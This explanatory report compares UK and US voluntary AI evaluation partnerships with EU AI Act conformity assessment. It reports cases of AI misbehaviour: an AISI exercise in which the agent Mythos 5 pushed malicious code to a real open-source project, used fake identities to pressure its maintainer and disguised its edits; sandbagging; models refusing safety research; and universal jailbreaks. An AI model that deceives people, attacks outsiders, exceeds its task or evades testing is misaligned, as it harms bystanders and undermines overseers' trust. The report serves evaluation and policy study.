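# Voluntary AI evaluation partnerships and binding regulation with conformity assessment: a comparison

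## Two ways of checking an AI system

A voluntary evaluation partnership is an agreement under which an AI developer lets an outside research body test its models without being legally required to. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. The United Kingdom and the United States check the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mainly through voluntary partnerships. The European Union has passed the AI Act, which requires certain AI systems to undergo conformity assessment before they are put on the market. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the British and American governments announced their testing institutes in November 2023.

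### Measuring, auditing and judging

An evaluation measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, lists what such tests look for: help for someone planning an attack, harms to society such as manipulation or bias, weak safeguards, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator. The evaluation produces a finding, usually a number with some interpretation.

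DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI released in October 2026, is a fairly typical example. Scale developed it in partnership with the US government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts assembled 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models generally got about half right, and the best got about 67%. Models that classed a question as potentially dangerous mostly answered it anyway. DualChem has no passing score, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that it is up to the government to decide whether 67% is too high.

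Evaluators of weapons risks often assess "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and UK governments, described the process in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. Researchers start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons. They then measure how much AI adds to a bad actor's capabilities and assess whether that increase poses a risk to society as a whole.

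An audit examines an organisation. Without prompting the model, the auditor of an AI developer could check whether the company ran the tests that its safety policy promises, who signed off on the release, and whether the records confirm this.

Conformity assessment ends in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system meets a requirement set in advance. Under the AI Act's narrow definition, given online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, it means demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils one particular section of the Act. An assessor may also run tests and inspect the company, so the three activities overlap in practice, but the final verdict distinguishes conformity assessment from the other two.

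Conformity assessment needs requirements precise enough to check a system against, but few have been agreed for the dangers that worry governments most. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or establish that its safeguards work. It therefore decided that its institute would not designate any system as "safe".

### The bodies that do the checking

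The UK government created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It did so because companies did most evaluations of their own advanced models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. The founding document gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

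Its American counterpart has had three names. The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for testing them, in support of an executive order President Biden had signed that week.

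On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre's new mandate was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a phrase that presumably covers the AI Act.

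The centre's third name followed a presidential order to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", reported at the end of September 2026 in Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) described the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about the technology. By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its tasks hardly changed. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the most convenient name for the body across all three periods. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year,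 about an eighth of AISI's.

Private evaluators work alongside the institutes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Its staff set out to learn whether models could carry out long tasks on their own, including dangerous ones such as copying themselves to new machines. Companies such as Scale build tests for governments and industry. None of these groups has public authority, and developers decide how much access to give them.

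The European Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 to supervise general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and to help implement the AI Act. The office is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to it are legally references to the Commission.

Most of the remaining institutions and procedures come from European product safety law, which also governs the CE mark on toys and medical devices. National market surveillance authorities police products on sale. National notifying authorities designate and monitor notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out third-party conformity assessment. Some candidates for this role are already notified bodies for medical devices. The AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but many countries were slow to act on them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law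 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges the delay.

### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates, and the European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date, gives the starting dates of the rules for each level. The Digital Omnibus postponed several of these dates.

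| Level of risk | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; "nudification" apps | Ban | February 2025; December 2026 for nudification apps |
| High | CV-sorting software; exam scoring; credit scoring; AI safety parts in regulated products | Conformity assessment, among other duties | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products |
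| Limited | Chatbots; AI-generated images | Duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026, with some later dates |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters; most video games | No specific duties | – |

As of December 2026, the Act did not yet require any provider to put a high-risk system through conformity assessment. Claims about how well the procedure works for AI are still mostly predictions based on experience with other products.

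The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, outside these four levels. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter; the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added it during the negotiations. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of products. Because this makes such models hard to classify by use, the Act classifies them by capability. Every provider has certain documentation duties. A provider whose model carries "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes such risk once training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. This chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission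 has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### The two regimes check different things

The institutes test frontier models, while the EU's conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems. People who compare the two often wrongly assume that a developer could send the same model through either.

Suppose a recruitment company builds a CV-sorting tool on another developer's frontier model. CAISI may have tested whether the model could help hackers or makers of biological weapons, but it has no particular reason to check whether the tool marks down older applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the recruitment company will have to show that its tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. This assessment will not show whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen.

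The closest European counterpart to the institutes' work is the chapter on general-purpose models. It contains no conformity assessment, so no notified body certifies a frontier model before release. The provider assesses its own model, and the AI Office supervises the provider. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared AISI with the AI Office. Both had the job of developing evaluations and watching for unforeseen risks, but only the AI Office could supervise the application of rules and investigate infringements. By March 2025, however, AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

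The two regimes nearly overlap when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most such systems. If one is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and must entrust the work to a notified body. A frontier developer could therefore deal with the AI Office over both its model and a product built on it, though the notified body would still assess the product.

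### Four dimensions of comparison

Since the two regimes check different things, it makes little sense to ask which is better overall. Four narrower questions are easier to answer.

Enforceability concerns what an authority can do when a developer refuses access or fails to meet a requirement. It depends on more than legal powers, because an authority may lack the staff or political backing to use them.

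Speed of guidance is the time between when a problem appears and when something a developer can act on is published, whether a testing method, a code or a technical standard. Regulation looks much slower if this time is counted from the proposal of a law rather than from the first request for a standard.

Reach is the range of developers and countries that a regime covers. A partnership covers the developers that sign it, while the AI Act covers any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Evaluators can also test models from developers outside a partnership. In 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose developer had published its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) for anyone to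 download.

The last dimension is flexibility versus stringency. Flexibility is how easily a regime can change what it checks. AISI can revise its tests at will, whereas most of the AI Act can change only through new legislation. The European Commission can, however, amend the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for systemic risk by itself. Stringency is how much a regime demands and how little room it leaves for complying in form only. More flexible regimes tend to be less stringent, but a rule can also be both hard to change and undemanding.

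### "Voluntary" and "binding" as ends of a scale

Few arrangements are purely voluntary or purely binding. The White House Accord, a set of commitments that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, is mostly voluntary. President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor the result. A testing agreement with an institute is somewhat more binding, since the developer can stay out but accepts agreed terms once it signs.

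The EU's Code of Practice is nearer the middle, because companies can choose whether to sign it but must meet the legal duties behind it either way. The same is true of harmonised standards, the European technical standards that spell out how to meet a law. A company doesn't have to follow them, but if it does, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standards cover (a "presumption of conformity").

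Conformity assessment can be legally required and still involve no outside assessor. Under one form, internal control, the provider assesses its own system. This may be lighter scrutiny than a developer accepts voluntarily when it gives AISI access to a model.

The Digital Omnibus sets different degrees of obligation. When the AI Office investigates a system under its supervision, it can ask for information by "simple request", which the company may decline, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office can also demand the information by formal decision, and a company that refuses can face a penalty for each day of delay. A company under investigation may offer commitments to settle the matter. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding, and the company can then be fined for breaking them.

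## How a voluntary evaluation partnership works

After a developer and a testing body agree on terms, the developer gives the testers access to a model, often before releasing it. The testers choose and run the tests, then report their findings to the developer. The developer decides what to fix. The public sees only part of the results, sometimes without the names of the models.

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. METR tested the model before deployment, AISI used it in cybersecurity exercises in July, and METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its risks in October.

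### The agreements

CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and carry out research with the developers. It can run tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group of national security experts from several agencies. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no power to delay a release and no penalty for withdrawing.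 NIST calls the changes developers make in response to testing "voluntary product improvements".

AISI has similar arrangements with the leading companies. On the same day as CAISI's announcement, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards. It also tells potential recruits that its staff have "priority access to top models".

### What the testers get to see

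Developers train chatbot models to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers may scan conversations and block harmful answers. When these safeguards block a request, a tester can't tell whether the model has the dangerous ability. According to NIST, developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI can also switch off developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

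Testers may also get an unfinished version of the model. This gives the developer time to act on the results, but further training can change the model after the tests. The developer can separately share internal information, such as its own test results, which matters more as models become too capable for the available tests.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. It chose a small set of tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish the upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and a small amount of extra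 evidence from Anthropic, the model's developer, supported the same conclusion. The judgement therefore depended in part on what Anthropic chose to share.

### Choosing and running the tests

Evaluators choose which tests to run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. The tests cover the dangers listed in AISI's founding document, and those for misuse concentrate on chemistry, biology and hacking.

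The simplest tests are sets of questions that software can mark. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in chemistry and more than 280 in biology. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first reached the expert level in 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than the experts.

AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to help anyone in a laboratory. It scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant at least one essential component was missing. AISI checked the scoring by trying some protocols in a real laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

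To measure uplift, AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. The AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The effect is large, though an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of success rates.

Other tests give a model tools and let it work through many steps without help, as an "agent". In a cyber range, for example, the agent tries to break into a simulated network and collects "flags", short pieces of text that prove it has completed a stage. In one range, the models in the report increasingly reached the easiest of the first three flags but rarely the other two.

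| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% on average in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% for the best model of early 2023 | Over 60% for two models by summer 2025 |
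| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |

These figures cover models released up to October 2025, when the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

The self-replication result was probably less alarming than it sounds, because AISI tested simplified versions of separate steps, such as buying computing power or copying a model to a new machine. The best models did well on the early steps but struggled with the later ones, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

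Scores also depend on how much effort the testers put in. An agent needs a "scaffold", the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a task into parts. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version could also match a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget. A low score may therefore be due more to a hurried test than to the model's limits, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

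The model could also distort the results by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". Models in AISI's experiments could do this when instructed to, but AISI had not caught one doing it spontaneously. AISI's methods for detecting sandbagging were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because an honest mistake can look like a deliberate one.

Alignment evaluations test whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, rather than what it is capable of doing. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports such tests on several Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had the models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, though the Opus 4.5 snapshot and another model, Sonnet 4.5, often refused to do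 the research. Both could distinguish an evaluation from real use, so their good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

### Reports, fixes and publication

Safeguard testing is the clearest example of a finding that leads to a repair. AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, which works across many such requests, in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Once a jailbreak is found, developers can retrain the model, add monitoring or block the attack.

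AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers about biological misuse from the earlier system. The expert had to devise a new attack for the later one, which took more than seven hours. AISI links such progress to several companies adding extra layers of protection and working to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

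The comparison shows that developers can make an attack take about 40 times as much work, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's findings. AISI did not name the two systems, which may come from different companies. Improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, and requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. The strength of safeguards was almost unrelated to a model's capability, and seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

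Reporting a weakness to the developer also helps only if the developer still controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep running the unpatched version and remove its protections.

Evaluators can find faults in a company's reasoning as well as in its models. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the automation of AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review anticipating changes to the report, and in May it published both reviews with an account of the differences. It said it would publish another update if Anthropic's revised text materially affected its opinions. The check was useful, but it was published about three months after the report.

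Most findings are never published in such detail. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave this total without results, and CAISI's publications were later halted, which limited what outsiders could learn. AISI publishes more, but its trends report mostly combines results without naming the models, so a reader can learn that some companies have weak safeguards but not which ones. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

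### A security-led procedure in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another form of voluntary testing, focused on hacking. The order aims to speed up AI innovation and improve security, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an outline by the Congressional Research Service. Government agencies were to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. A model above a threshold would count as a "covered frontier model", a category the agencies had until 1 August to define.

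The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, describes the steps. A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give agencies access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive it early. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

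The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, which may be some time before the public launch. Officials could in principle learn of a model's hacking abilities while only the developer had it, and help decide which organisations should use it first to strengthen their defences. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the conditions of access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders.

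The procedure is narrower than CAISI's agreements because only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it qualifies. A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but poor at hacking would not be covered. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still seem to be within the order's terms, although a week might be too short for tests on long tasks.

Publishing the benchmark could show attackers which capabilities to look for and let developers train their models to the test, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, said the order had left open the important question of how to decide which models qualify. The framework that agencies were supposed to design has not been published.

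The order does not allow this part of it to be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted by Taft. A developer that declines to take part does not violate the order.

### The limits of invited access

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a voluntary evaluation depends on the terms on which the developer invites the evaluator. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend.

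In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm. It considered severe, unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, and thought its protections were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even then. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If they do, reassuring test results are less reliable, which weakens several parts of the argument at once.

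METR's review of this section appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

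The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they were still assessing the company's account of its evidence, and they lacked the broader access to Anthropic's information that they needed to check it.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes to wording and methodology but did not change any conclusions. The veto still matters when reading a series of such reviews, because the public may never hear of one that a company blocks.

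Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced broader access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did, and to see information too sensitive to publish.

METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. It had used extensive non-public data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

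Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed, in general terms, the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

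A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why the deeper access mattered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator with only public information would have struggled to challenge Anthropic on this point.

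In the October round, METR saw relatively little and could publish all of its review. In the November round it saw far more, but had to withhold much of its best evidence. Deeper access improves the evaluator's judgement but requires the public to take more of that judgement on trust.

Even a thorough test of the model can miss some failures. Anthropic disclosed in the August report that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported that 133 million chats took place without them. A tester attacking the public version would have found the classifiers working throughout that period, so finding the gap required examining how the company used its own models.

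METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already taken a broader approach, assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The pilot had a one-month assessment window and again required the companies' participation.

### Testing can endanger outsiders

Reduced safeguards and realistic conditions make a test informative, but they can also make it dangerous. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber exercise acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an experiment that compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

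In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

The most serious case began as an ordinary exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an error in the instructions put the intended route off limits, which made the task very difficult or perhaps impossible within the rules. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. It looked there for the source of the machine's software and settled on a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

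The agent submitted malicious code to this project, then created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

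The faulty instructions explain only part of this behaviour. AISI found that agents sometimes acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not explicitly forbidden the agents to deceive people or use the internet for attacks, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need such instructions. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

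The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself in real time. Such a system might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

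AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. But it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that alert people, rather than a reliable technical barrier, had prevented it. It tightened its rules on internet access, began introducing real-time monitoring and added checks that tasks could be solved by the intended route. It also planned an independent review by METR.

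The incident in AISI's exercise showed what Mythos 5 might do to people who got in its way, which a test of skill alone would have missed. METR's 38 tasks in June had measured how well the model could do difficult work. There were few cases in AISI's exercise and the conditions were unusual, so the results do not show how often the model would act this way in ordinary use. AISI was also unsure how far the agents had understood that their targets were real.

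AISI (2026) investigated that question by replaying the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Constantin reported that Anthropic, in its parallel analysis, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Newer Claude models began the attack far less often in replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

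## How conformity assessment works under the EU AI Act

Conformity assessment puts the burden of proof on the provider, the company that develops an AI system (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name. The deployer, the business or public body that uses the system, has some separate duties.

The European Union changed several steps of the procedure in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text includes the changes.

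### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device. The AI must be either the product itself or a "safety component" of it, and the law on that product must already require an outside body to assess the product. The Digital Omnibus clarified that AI used only for convenience or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that shortens the wait for a lift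 normally would not.

Cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery follow a separate path. The Act's requirements will reach them mainly through the laws on those products.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise this reliance on product laws. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks assessors' competence, but write in their own names. Most of the product laws are older than the AI Act, and their risk categories do not account for AI. Adding AI can make a low-risk product more dangerous, yet the AI Act does not classify it as high-risk if the product law requires no outside assessment.

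A provider can also conclude that its system is exempt even though Annex III lists the use. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a human assessment. It never covers systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work.

The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. The Omnibus removed the short summary of the reasons from the database entry, so outsiders can now see which condition the provider relies on, but not why it thinks the system meets that condition.

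### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems, beginning with risk management. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in likely misuse, then reduce them and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must also test the system before sale, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. For a CV-screening tool, the provider might have to decide the largest acceptable gap in rejection rates between equally qualified men and women, since the Act doesn't specify one.

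Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It may exceptionally process sensitive information such as ethnicity for this purpose if other data would not be adequate, and must delete the information once it has corrected the bias.

The technical documentation must be complete enough for an authority or notified body to judge whether the system complies. It describes the main design choices, the origin of the data, the expected accuracy for particular groups of people, and the tests, with dated and signed reports. The system must also log events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

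The provider must give deployers instructions that explain what the system can do, how accurate it is and when it may fail. The design must let a person oversee the system, override its output and stop it. The provider must also account for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

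Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected conditions, and the cybersecurity measures must address attacks such as tampering with training data. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a CV-screening tool or a face recognition system. The provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks.

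Harmonised standards are meant to turn these broad requirements into specifications that engineers can apply, but they are late. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can under certain conditions write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. A provider that does not follow these specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

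### The quality management system

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for how it designs, tests and changes its AI systems. These policies and procedures must cover data handling, incident reporting and communication with authorities, and specify which managers and staff are responsible for what.

A company can use one quality management system for several products, and the effort should be proportionate to the company's size. Only the very smallest firms could originally simplify parts of the system, but the Omnibus extended this option to most small and medium-sized firms, as long as they have no partner or linked companies. The procedures must still achieve the same level of protection.

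### Internal control and assessment by a notified body

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. Under internal control, which Annex VI describes in about half a page, the provider makes three checks:

- its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- the technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements;
- the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

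If the provider is satisfied with its own answers, it can move on to the declaration of conformity without applying to anyone or receiving a certificate.

The alternative procedure, in Annex VII, begins when the provider applies to a notified body of its choice. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body. The notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data.

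A notified body can ask for more evidence or more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify conformity.

The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the provider can apply to renew it. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer complies.

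| Type of system | Route | Does an outsider assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control | No |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Provider chooses | Only if the provider wants it |
| Biometrics, with standards and specifications missing or not fully applied | Notified body | Yes |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually, though some product laws allow self-assessment if standards cover all the requirements |

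In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, no outside assessor has to check an AI system before it goes into use, although the law still binds its provider. These systems include software that scores exams, helps authorities examine asylum applications or serves as a lie detector for the police.

The Commission can move these areas to the notified-body route without a new law. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Commission must consider how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies can handle the extra work.

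### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system, states that it complies and gives the name and function of the person who signed it. The provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", even if a notified body has certified the system. The provider must keep the declaration and the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

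The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. If the marking on a CV-screening tool has no number, the provider did its own assessment. Buyers may not know this and could easily mistake the marking for independent approval.

Jacobs and colleagues warn providers not to read too much into the CE mark. It gives access to the market but does not protect a company from product liability claims, and a completed assessment often does not prove that the product meets every mandatory safety requirement.

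Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database before sale. The entry includes the system's purpose, a copy of the declaration of conformity and usually the instructions for use, but not the technical documentation. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section of the database, and systems for critical infrastructure in national registers. AI in regulated products is exempt unless Annex III also lists its use.

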